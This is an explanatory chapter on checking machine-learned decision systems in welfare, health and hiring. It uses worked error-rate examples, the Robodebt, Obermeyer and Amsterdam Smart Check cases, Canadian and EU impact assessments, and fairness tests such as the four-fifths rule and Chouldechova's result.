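# Checks and balances for decision systems that learn from data

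## What a learned decision rule is and why it needs checks

Organisations use computer systems to decide, or help staff decide, who gets a job interview or a loan, which benefit claims to investigate and which patients receive extra care. Some of these systems apply rules that people wrote. Others apply a learned rule, which is a decision rule whose details come from running a training procedure on data about past cases. The decision system includes the learned rule and everything else that contributes to a decision, namely staff, procedures, incoming data and a cut-off for action. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make decisions about people. If another company built the model and sells it or access to it, that company is the vendor.

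Automated decisions are older than machine learning. They include traditional systems that calculate a rate of payment from a formula, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a Senate committee's inquiry. A lawyer or an official can check such a formula by comparing it with the statute. A learned rule is harder to check because there is no written formula to compare until training has produced one, and the result may be difficult to read.

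### Written rules and fitted rules

Suppose a benefits office wants to find claims it has overpaid. A programmer could write a rule that flags a claim if declared income differs from tax records by more than 10%. Anyone can work out that this rule flags a claim with a 12% gap. A reviewer can also find the person who chose 10% and ask why.

To get a learned rule, the office starts with examples, such as several years of closed claims. Each example holds facts about the claim and a recorded outcome. The office then picks a target, the recorded quantity that the model should predict. Here the target is whether an investigator recorded an overpayment. The training procedure gives each fact a weight, adds up the weighted facts and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

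The weights start out arbitrary, so the scores are poor at first. The procedure scores every past claim and computes a penalty that grows with the distance between the score and the outcome. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the score if the claim contained a recorded overpayment, and of 1 minus the score if it didn't. For a claim with a recorded overpayment, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30. The procedure adjusts the weights slightly to lower the total penalty, scores all the claims again, and repeats until further adjustments no longer reduce the total.

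Suppose that training on two facts ends with this invented rule:

z = −3 + 0.05 × (income gap in %) + 0.6 × (changes of address in the past year)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The office still has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts on a case. Suppose it chooses 0.25. A claimant with an income gap of 12% who has not moved house scores 0.08, so the system leaves the claim alone. A claimant with a gap of only 4% who has moved three times scores 0.27, so the system flags the claim for investigation. The programmer's 10% rule would have flagged the first claim and left the second alone.

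People chose the examples, the facts, the target and the threshold. But nobody decided that a change of address should count for as much as 12 percentage points of income gap; that weight came from the data. *Artificial intelligence accountability of public administration* quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who describes machine learning as ordinary computing in reverse: the data and the desired result go in, and the algorithm comes out.

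### What a reviewer can and cannot read

The program that fitted this rule is short and general, and the same code would have produced different weights from different past claims. A reviewer who reads it therefore learns how the office found its rule but almost nothing about whom the rule will flag. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) makes this point against the common demand that agencies publish their source code. It argues that even experts struggle to predict what ordinary software will do by reading its code, and that this approach works especially badly for machine learning. The reviewer needs the fitted weights and the training data, and also needs to see what the system does on actual cases.

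Someone who has a model's weights may still not understand its decisions. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish two difficulties that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if someone with full access to it still cannot follow how it works, which is often the case for models with hundreds of interacting inputs. A model is nonintuitive if someone can follow it but cannot see why the relationships it uses should hold. The rule above has only three numbers and is easy to follow, but it is nonintuitive because it is unclear why moving house should make an overpayment more likely.

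One possible explanation is that people who move miss letters and forget to update their records. Another is that past investigators opened more files on people in insecure housing and so found more overpayments among them. In *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, O'Sullivan (2026) argues that welfare agencies regularly run into the second problem because they train fraud models on historical enforcement data, which over-represents closely watched groups. He lists frequent changes of address among the variables that act as proxies, or stand-ins, for a precarious life. Either explanation would produce the same weight of 0.6, so a reviewer cannot tell from the weight which is true.

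Selbst and Barocas think that most people bridge this gap by intuition, reading a description of the rule and asking whether it seems reasonable. This works when a rule is obviously good or obviously bad, but it fails for patterns that nobody would have guessed, which are a large part of what makes machine learning worth using. They propose also examining the record of the model's development, including the options that the developers rejected and the constraints they worked under. They claim only that such a record can sometimes justify a rule, which seems right, because a careful, well-documented process can still produce a rule that treats some people badly. Someone has to examine the outcomes to find that out.

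A deployer is also not excused because its model is hard to interpret. As Kroll and colleagues point out, choosing a model that nobody can interpret over one that people can is a design decision, and the organisation can answer for it like any other.

### Robodebt

A rule can be readable and still be unlawful. Robodebt, the Australian government's debt-recovery scheme from July 2015 to November 2019, used such a rule. The system took a person's income from tax office records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of a period, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the averaged figure suggested an overpayment, the person had to explain the difference, and the government raised a debt if the explanation was insufficient.

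Programmers wrote this rule by hand. The government had hoped to use artificial intelligence, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, but Data61, the data science arm of the national science agency, advised that the data might not be good enough. The scheme instead used coded business rules, which the royal commission into the scheme later described as "extremely rigid", as iTnews reported in *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

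For example, a casual worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaging that over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so benefits she was entitled to look like overpayments.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy wrote that senior officials and ministers should have seen that many people on benefits do casual or intermittent work, so their income is not constant. The court declared that a debt decision was invalid if it rested solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person had earned at a constant rate. The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for such debts. It had claimed at least A$1.763 billion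 from about 433,000 people on this basis and recovered about A$751 million.

The government kept the Robodebt scheme going despite numerous tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging, and despite legal advice that the practice was unlawful. Justice Beach recorded this when approving a further A$475 million in compensation in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The readable rule helped tribunal members see what was wrong and explain it, but their decisions in individual cases did not stop the scheme.

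A learned rule could carry the same flaw less visibly. Suppose an agency trained a model on past debts, many of which officials had raised by averaging. The unlawful assumption would then be in the target the model learns to predict, so a reviewer would not find it in the code. According to iTnews, the royal commission had a similar worry that more complex systems make it harder to understand where and how a failure arose.

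### An invented benefits office and its errors

To say how well or badly a system performs, one has to count its mistakes, and an invented case makes the counting easier to follow. A benefits office scores 10,000 claims a year. Of these, 8,000 come from people in group A and 2,000 from people in group B. The two are protected groups, meaning that the people in each share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. The system flags 1,440 claims for investigation. Half of them, 720, turn out to contain an overpayment and 720 do not. Suppose also that 1,000 of the 10,000 claims contain an overpayment, whether or not anyone finds it. The full count is then:

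| | Overpayment | No overpayment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 720 | 720 | 1,440 |
| Not flagged | 280 | 8,280 | 8,560 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The system flags 720 of the 9,000 people it should not flag, and this share, 8%, is the false positive rate. It also flags 720 of the 1,000 people it should flag, and this share, 72%, is the detection rate. Precision is the share of all flagged people who should be flagged, which is 720 of 1,440, or 50%.

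The 720 mistaken flags look minor as a false positive rate, since only 8% of correct claims are flagged, but serious as a loss of precision, since half of all flagged claims turn out to be correct. The two figures differ so much because correct claims outnumber overpaid ones by nine to one. If only 500 claims contained an overpayment, and the system still caught 72% of overpayments and wrongly flagged 8% of correct claims, it would flag 360 claims rightly and 760 wrongly, and precision would fall to 32%. An organisation that publishes only one of these figures gives the public little information about the system's mistakes.

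Overall accuracy is an even worse summary. The system handles 9,000 of the 10,000 claims correctly (720 plus 8,280), so it is 90% accurate, but a system that never flagged anyone would be just as accurate.

A real office could not fill in the whole table, because it investigates only the claims that the system flags. It would know about the 720 overpayments and 720 correct claims among those, but not about the 280 overpayments that the system missed. To estimate that number, it would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims. In a sample of 500, it should expect to find about 16 overpayments. Without such a sample, the office can report its precision but can only guess at its detection rate. An overpayment also does not imply fraud, since either the claimant or the office may have made an honest mistake.

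All these figures describe the 10,000 claims as a whole. Ferrara (2026) stresses in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a system can be highly accurate on average while systematically disadvantaging particular groups. Reviewers therefore also compute error rates separately for groups A and B.

### What counts as treating people properly

Judging whether an error rate of 8% is ethical requires a standard to measure it against. The most definite standard is the law. For the benefits office, this includes the statute that sets out who is entitled to what, the law against discrimination, and due process, which requires a fair procedure before the state acts against someone. The office may also have made public promises that go beyond the law, for example that a caseworker will read every flagged file before any payment stops. An auditor can test those promises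 too. The people affected also have claims of their own, whether or not a law or policy recognises them. These are not to be investigated without good reason, to be able to find out why they were investigated, and to have someone listen to their explanation.

These standards can conflict. The office has a duty to protect public money, and claimants whose payments are correct want to be left alone. A higher threshold would spare some of the 720 people the system wrongly flags, but would probably add to the 280 overpayments it misses. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. O'Sullivan notes that the state gained from correct accusations, while the falsely accused families bore the harm of the wrong ones. Openness causes another conflict. Claimants would like to know how the system selects them, but Kroll and colleagues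 warn that publishing the details of such rules can help cheats avoid them.

There is also disagreement about how much testing can establish. Kroll and colleagues say a system has "procedural regularity" if it applies announced rules consistently in every case. They state that this does not make the rules good policy, and Robodebt could have passed such a test. O'Sullivan goes further and argues that flagging poor families at equal rates across racial groups solves nothing if mass surveillance of the poor is wrong to begin with. That is a moral argument about the policy, and measuring error rates cannot confirm or refute it. A good test result therefore does not establish whether the office should run the system at all.

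### Who can check whom

Several parties are in a position to catch a fault in the benefits office's system, and each has a different view of it.

| Party | Can usually see | Often cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (in-house staff or a vendor) | Training data, code, weights, test results | What happens to people after a flag |
| Internal reviewer (same organisation, did not build the system) | Project documents, complaints, legal advice | The inside of a vendor's model, if the contract keeps it closed |
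| Outside auditor | Whatever the contract or the law opens up | The scoring formula, the informal history of the project |
| Caseworker | One claim at a time, with the file and the claimant's account | Patterns across thousands of claims |
| Affected person | Their own circumstances and the office's letter | The score, the weights, how others fared |
| Regulator | What it has the legal power to demand | What the organisation withholds or never recorded |

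Developers see more of a decision system than anyone else, but that does not make them the best judges of it. Ferrara writes that outside auditors of ranking systems in hiring or credit typically get the inputs, the protected characteristics and the resulting ranking, but not the scoring function. O'Sullivan observes that someone whom a welfare system flags rarely sees the score, let alone the training data or the weights, so the burden of proof falls on the party with the least information. Yet that person may be the only one who knows a relevant fact, such as that she earned nothing in the second half of the year.

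Full public disclosure has drawbacks. de Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, examines objections to it, including the loss of privacy when datasets become public, the gaming of published algorithms and the loss of companies' competitive edge. Kroll and colleagues propose a technical way around part of the problem. An agency can fix its rule in advance with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope, and later prove that a given decision came from that rule without making the rule public. This would reassure a claimant who suspects that an official singled her out, but it would not show whether the rule was fair.

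Formal powers of inspection are limited too, because inspectors depend on what others give them. In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints against the government, during a 2017 investigation, while Robodebt was still running. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had already recommended legally requiring departments to assist the Ombudsman's investigations and strengthening the Ombudsman's power to obtain information. It also recommended that agencies make business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

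## Choosing what the system predicts, and whether to build it

The earliest check on a decision system comes before training, when the organisation chooses what the system will predict. Organisations rarely have a record of what they care about, such as how ill a patient is or whether a claim is correct, so they use something they did record, such as past spending or past findings of overpayment. If the gap between what they care about and what they recorded is wider for one group than for another, a model can predict the recorded measure accurately and still treat one group badly.

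### Cost as a stand-in for illness

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

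The researchers had the scores, the inputs, the target and the patients' later medical records, which outsiders almost never get together. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were in worse health.

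The reason is that the health system spends $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The paper suggests several causes, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts cost accurately will understate how ill Black patients are.

The researchers then trained three new models that differed only in their target, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

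| Target | Black patients' share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, and the new group accounted for somewhat less of the spending.

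The paper also reports a much larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%, which readers can easily mistake for the effect of changing the target. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) make this mistake in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. The figure comes from a simulation that kept the original scores. Whenever a White patient just above the cut-off was healthier than a Black patient just below it, the researchers swapped the two, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The result measures the size of the disparity, and no retrained model achieved it.

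After outsiders found the problem, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed their finding. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, by using a new target that combined health with cost. The doctors who made the enrolment decisions had corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health.

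A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy, since a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. It is a closer proxy than cost, and the researchers could show this because they had laboratory results to check it against.

### Records that show where investigators looked

A benefits office has a harder problem, because its own past decisions produced the records. Suppose it serves 1,000 claimants in the north of a city and 1,000 in the south, and 100 in each district are overpaid. Investigators have checked a random 20% of claimants in the north and a random 40% in the south, and found every overpayment among those they checked.

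| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overpaid | 100 | 100 |
| Investigated | 200 | 400 |
| Overpayments on record | 20 | 40 |

If the office treats every claim without a recorded overpayment as correct, the overpayment rate in its training data is 2% in the north and 4% in the south. The true rate is 10% in both districts, but a model trained on these data will score southern claimants about twice as high because investigators checked southern claims more often.

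Using the model can then appear to confirm the error. If the office divides next year's 600 investigations in proportion to the scores, it will again check 200 people in the north and 400 in the south, and again find 20 and 40 overpayments. If it sends all 600 investigations to the district with the higher scores, it will find 60 overpayments in the south and none in the north, and the next model will learn that northern claimants are never overpaid.

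The office could train the model only on investigated claims. That works in this example, where 20 of 200 and 40 of 400 are both 10%, but only because investigators chose claims at random. If northern investigators had acted only on strong tip-offs and found overpayments in 50 of their 200 cases, the northern rate would appear to be 25%, and the model would be wrong in the other direction. A random sample of claims from both districts would give a sound target, but the office would have to investigate people it had no reason to suspect.

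Similar problems arise elsewhere. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that hiring models often predict supervisors' ratings, which reflect the supervisors' prejudices, and that policing models predict recorded crime, which depends partly on where police patrol.

An auditor who compared the benefits model's scores with the office's records would find that they match, at 2% and 4%. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective can therefore certify an unequal policy. They want auditors of every consequential system to ask who defined the problem and what alternatives they considered, who controls the data and the model, who benefits and who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. Their argument applies to audits that take the target as given, but Obermeyer and colleagues, who also checked a finished product from outside, could identify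 the wrong target because they had health measurements that did not depend on cost. The benefits auditor would need an equivalent, such as the random sample, and many organisations have never collected one.

### What an impact assessment asks

An impact assessment is a written examination of a proposed system's purpose and likely effects, which an organisation completes before committing to use the system. The benefits office with 10,000 claims a year might carry one out as follows.

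1. State the purpose without mentioning a model. "Reduce overpayments" is a purpose; "predict which claims investigators would find overpaid" is a target, and the office should explain how the two differ.
2. Identify the people affected. These include the 720 people wrongly flagged each year, anyone who depends on their income, and claimants who would struggle to answer an official letter.
3. Compare alternatives, including no model. Investigating 1,440 claims at random, as many as the model flags, would find about 144 overpayments, far fewer than the model's 720. But the office does not choose at random now, so it should measure how many its caseworkers find. It should also consider measures that need no investigation, such as reminding people to report a change in income.
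4. Judge how severe an error would be and whether the office could reverse it. A request for a payslip is a nuisance. If the office suspends a payment by mistake, it can pay the arrears later, but it cannot undo an eviction.
5. Consult claimants and caseworkers while the design can still change.
6. Set the conditions for refusal in advance and name the person who can enforce them. The office might refuse to proceed if its only available target mostly reflects past enforcement, or if the model finds no more overpayments than caseworkers do.

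The last step matters most, because without it an assessment can record a serious objection and have no effect on the decision.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Federal departments in Canada must complete a questionnaire for each automated decision system. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover why the department is automating the decision, whom the decision affects, how long its effects last, and whether the department can reverse them. The score places a project on one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact. Higher levels have stricter requirements, for example on peer review and human involvement in decisions.

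A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score. Suppose the benefits office scores 90 points for risk, or 53% of the maximum. That puts the project at Level III, "high impact". If the office also scores 62 points for mitigation, its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and the project drops to Level II.

The scoring has weaknesses. Consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could earn none of those 10 and still qualify for the deduction. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option, so not knowing about a risk makes the project look safer. No score requires a department to abandon a project.

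The timing is better, because departments should complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes live. They must also publish the final results. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that the rules cover systems that only support a decision, so having an official make the final decision does not exempt a department. The duty does not apply to private companies. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) reports that a general AI bill lapsed when parliament dissolved before the 2025 election. The privacy bill that the government introduced in June 2026 leaves AI out, though it would impose some duties on organisations that use automated decision systems.

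### The European Union's assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers of "high-risk" systems, the Act's category for sensitive uses, to assess the systems' impact on fundamental rights. These deployers are public bodies, providers of public services, and financial firms that use AI for credit scoring or to assess risk for some kinds of insurance, according to CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025). They must describe how they will use the system, identify the groups it affects, assess the risks, and arrange ways to reduce them and provide redress. The Act encourages but does not require them to involve affected groups where appropriate.

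No deployer has to do this yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by EDRi, a network of digital-rights campaigners that opposed the amendments, gives the new date for most of these uses as 2 December 2027. Public authorities have a separate transitional deadline of 2 August 2030. EDRi warns that the delay gives companies a reason to bring systems to market early, because systems on sale before December 2027 may escape the full duties unless someone substantially modifies them.

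The amendments kept the assessment but let deployers meet parts of it by citing a data protection impact assessment, which European privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. This saves work where the two overlap. EDRi worries that deployers will treat the data protection assessment as sufficient, although in practice it tends to focus on data security. The benefits office could store its records securely and still train its model on a distorted target.

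Neither the Canadian nor the European procedure gives people the right to stop a system that will judge them. Ragnedda and Ruiu point to a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that does include an explicit decision by the organisation on whether to go ahead, but the framework is voluntary.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam carried out most of these steps, and the results are unusually well documented. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for its investigators to examine. It gave its code and several versions of the model to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, which worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* covers the technical findings. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's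 High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) covers the wider story.

The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find real errors in a higher share of them. It chose a type of model that people can interpret, gave it 15 facts about each applicant, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. It carried out data protection and human rights assessments. Its data protection officer, an independent data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

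The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age. But in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate, but the city continued the experiment.

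The target had the same weakness as the one in the north-and-south example. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether caseworkers had judged the application "investigation worthy". The city admitted that these judgements were subjective. More than half of the training cases had that label, but in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

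The city first tested the model on past applications, and investigators re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. To measure fairness, the city calculated the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged. By this measure, applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do, and found that caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often.

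Engineers then changed how much each past case counted and retrained the model, which almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the government's national Algorithm Register, the city said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it chose cases better than staff did. The entry still included both claims in September 2025, long after the pilot had contradicted them.

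That pilot ran for a few months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and a flagged application was hardly more likely to deserve investigation. Bias also returned, but in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than non-citizens. Lighthouse Reports found that applicants with children, a group the city had not checked, also fared worse.

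Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which is unsurprising given how many suspicious cases the training data contained. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal is harder to explain, though chance may account for part of it, because 1,600 applications is a small number for comparing mistakes between groups. The city also made it difficult to compare the model with caseworkers, because the model replaced their selection during the pilot and there were no human choices from the same period.

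The project team wanted to keep testing for about another year, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Whether the checks worked

On one view they did. The city said beforehand what it would measure, tried the model on a limited number of people, and stopped when the results were poor. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, by contrast, went on for years. Some of those involved think the city gave up too easily. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that ending it also meant returning to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

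Others think the city should never have started the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, said the city had used every tool responsible-AI experts recommend on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". He doubted that past behaviour could justify judging what an applicant would do, and suggested that the city instead look for people who do not claim benefits they are entitled to. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, objected that councillors heard about the project only in the month set for the pilot's launch, and that the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents.

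The evidence supports the first view only on performance. The pilot exposed failures that the earlier tests had missed, and the city acted on them. But the Participation Council had objected to the system's purpose 20 months before the project ended. Its objection changed the list of variables but could not stop the work. A better pilot result would not have answered that objection, and the city would probably have expanded the system. Stopping the model also did not help the applicants whom caseworkers wrongly flag. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

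## Testing outcomes across groups of people

Amsterdam discovered the bias in Smart Check by comparing how often the model wrongly flagged people in different groups. Any organisation that keeps records of its decisions can make this comparison without understanding the model, and so can an outsider who obtains the records. The same system can pass or fail depending on what the tester chooses to count.

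### What to compare

The tester starts by choosing the groups. Discrimination law lists some, usually including sex and ethnicity, but groups not on the list can also fare badly, as applicants with children did in Amsterdam. Combinations of characteristics matter too, because a system can have acceptable results for women overall and for Black people overall while treating Black women badly. But combining characteristics soon makes the groups small. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands give 40 groups, so 2,000 claims would leave an average of 50 claims in each.

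The tester next chooses which outcome to compare. The simplest is the share of each group that gets the favourable decision, such as an interview recommendation or, in a benefits office, no investigation. Comparing error rates is harder, because the benefits office would also need to check a random sample of unflagged claims.

The tester must also choose the unit of analysis, meaning which decisions to count together. Suppose a model screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, and 500 Black and 500 White people apply for each.

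| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 350 (70%) | 250 (50%) |
| Finance | 150 (30%) | 250 (50%) |
| Both together | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) |

The totals are identical, but a Black applicant for the finance job has only three-fifths of a White applicant's chance.

Testers also choose whether to compare everyone in each group or only people who are alike in relevant respects. In Ferrara's example, a gender gap in a ranking stems from a difference in education. His method removes the parts of the ranking and the protected characteristic that the relevant facts can predict, then measures whether the remainders are still associated. The result depends on which facts the tester accepts as relevant. For example, a tester who accepted cost as relevant would have found little wrong with the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

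Finally, organisations often keep protected characteristics out of a model, but they still need to know who belongs to which group to test its results. They can ask people, though many decline to answer, or they can estimate membership from other data. Suppose that 60% of people with a claimant's surname belong to group B, and that her neighbourhood is 40% group B in a city that is 20% group B. If surname and neighbourhood are independent within each group, the probability that she belongs to group B is 80%. The tester can then count her as 0.8 of a person in B and 0.2 of a person in A.

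Random mistakes in these estimates make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a system flags 12% of group A and 24% of group B, and one in five people under each label belongs to the other group. The tester will measure 14.4% and 21.6%. Mistakes that are not random can make the gap look smaller or larger.

### The four-fifths rule and the effect of chance

The impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the rate of the most favoured group. Under the four-fifths rule, part of guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a hiring procedure has an "adverse impact" on the group. If a model recommends 50% of applicants in group A and 38% of those in group B, the ratio for group B is 38/50, or 0.76, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

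If each group has only 50 applicants, the gap comes down to 25 recommendations against 19, and luck could easily account for it. A two-proportion z-test measures how surprising a gap would be if both groups really had the same chance:

p̂ = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p̂ is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96, which would happen about 5% of the time if both groups had the same chance of being selected.

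In the example, p̂ is 0.44. With 50 people in each group, chance typically produces a gap of about 0.10, so z is about 1.2. With 200 in each group, chance typically produces a gap of about 0.05, so z is about 2.4. The ratio is 0.76 in both cases, but only the larger sample gives good evidence that the model favours group A.

Significance is not enough by itself either. With 10,000 people in each group and selection rates of 50% and 48%, z is 2.8, although the ratio of the rates is 0.96, which looks harmless. Testers therefore often look for both a low ratio and a significant gap.

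Ferrara argues that fixed thresholds such as the four-fifths rule raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. He proposes using different statistical tests for large and small groups and stating the smallest gap that a sample of a given size could reveal. With 50 people in each group and a 50% selection rate in one, the rate in the other would have to fall to 30% before z reached 1.96. So "no significant difference" in a small group is only weak evidence of equal treatment.

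A tester who examines many positions or groups should expect some significant gaps by chance alone, about five in every 100 positions with no real disparity. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction addresses this by requiring stronger evidence. The tester first converts each z into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if chance were the only cause, and lists the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten tests, the limit is 0.005 for the smallest p-value, 0.010 for the next, and so on up to 0.050 for the largest. The tester then finds the last p-value on the list that is within its limit, and reports that result and all those earlier on the list.

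Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040, and the other five are above 0.2. All five would count as significant without the correction, but only the first three do with it. The method keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported results to at most 5%, but misses some real disparities as a result.

### The benefits office, group by group

Suppose the benefits office has now investigated a random sample of unflagged claims from each group. It concludes that 10% of group A's 8,000 claims contain an overpayment, and 20% of group B's 2,000. That makes 1,200 overpayments in total, more than the 1,000 assumed earlier, so the system's detection rate falls from 72% to 60%. The 1,440 flags divide as follows:

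| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Claims with an overpayment | 800 | 400 |
| Flagged claims | 960 | 480 |
| Rightly flagged | 480 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 480 | 240 |
| Share of all claims flagged | 12% | 24% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 15% |

A claimant in group B whose payments are correct is more than twice as likely to be investigated as one in group A. The office could defend this system by pointing out that a flag is equally reliable in both groups and that the system finds the same share of overpayments in each.

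The four-fifths rule would not reveal that the system flags group B twice as often as group A. The favourable outcome is avoiding a flag, which 88% of group A and 76% of group B do. The ratio is 76/88, or 0.86, so the system passes. Comparing the flag rates directly gives 12/24, or 0.5. A ratio of favourable outcomes is a poor measure when nearly everyone gets the favourable outcome. A system that flagged 1% of group A and 20% of group B would still pass, with a ratio of 0.81. The z-test does not have this weakness, because z has the same size whether the tester counts flags or their absence. Here z is 13.7, which makes chance an implausible explanation for the difference.

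### Why the measures conflict

The unequal false positive rates follow from arithmetic. Suppose a group has N people and a share p of them are overpaid. A system with detection rate D rightly flags D × p × N people. If its precision is P, then for every P people it rightly flags, it wrongly flags 1 − P, so it wrongly flags D × p × N × (1 − P)/P people. Dividing this by the (1 − p) × N people whose payments are correct gives:

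False positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − P) / P] × D

The false positive rate is (0.1/0.9) × 1 × 0.6, or 6.7%, for group A and (0.2/0.8) × 1 × 0.6, or 15%, for group B. If the share of flags that are correct (P) and the share of overpayments found (D) are the same in both groups, but the share of people overpaid (p) is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the system never flags anyone wrongly or never finds an overpayment. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017 in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*.

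In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as White defendants. The vendor replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true, because Black defendants in the data had a higher recorded rate of reoffending.

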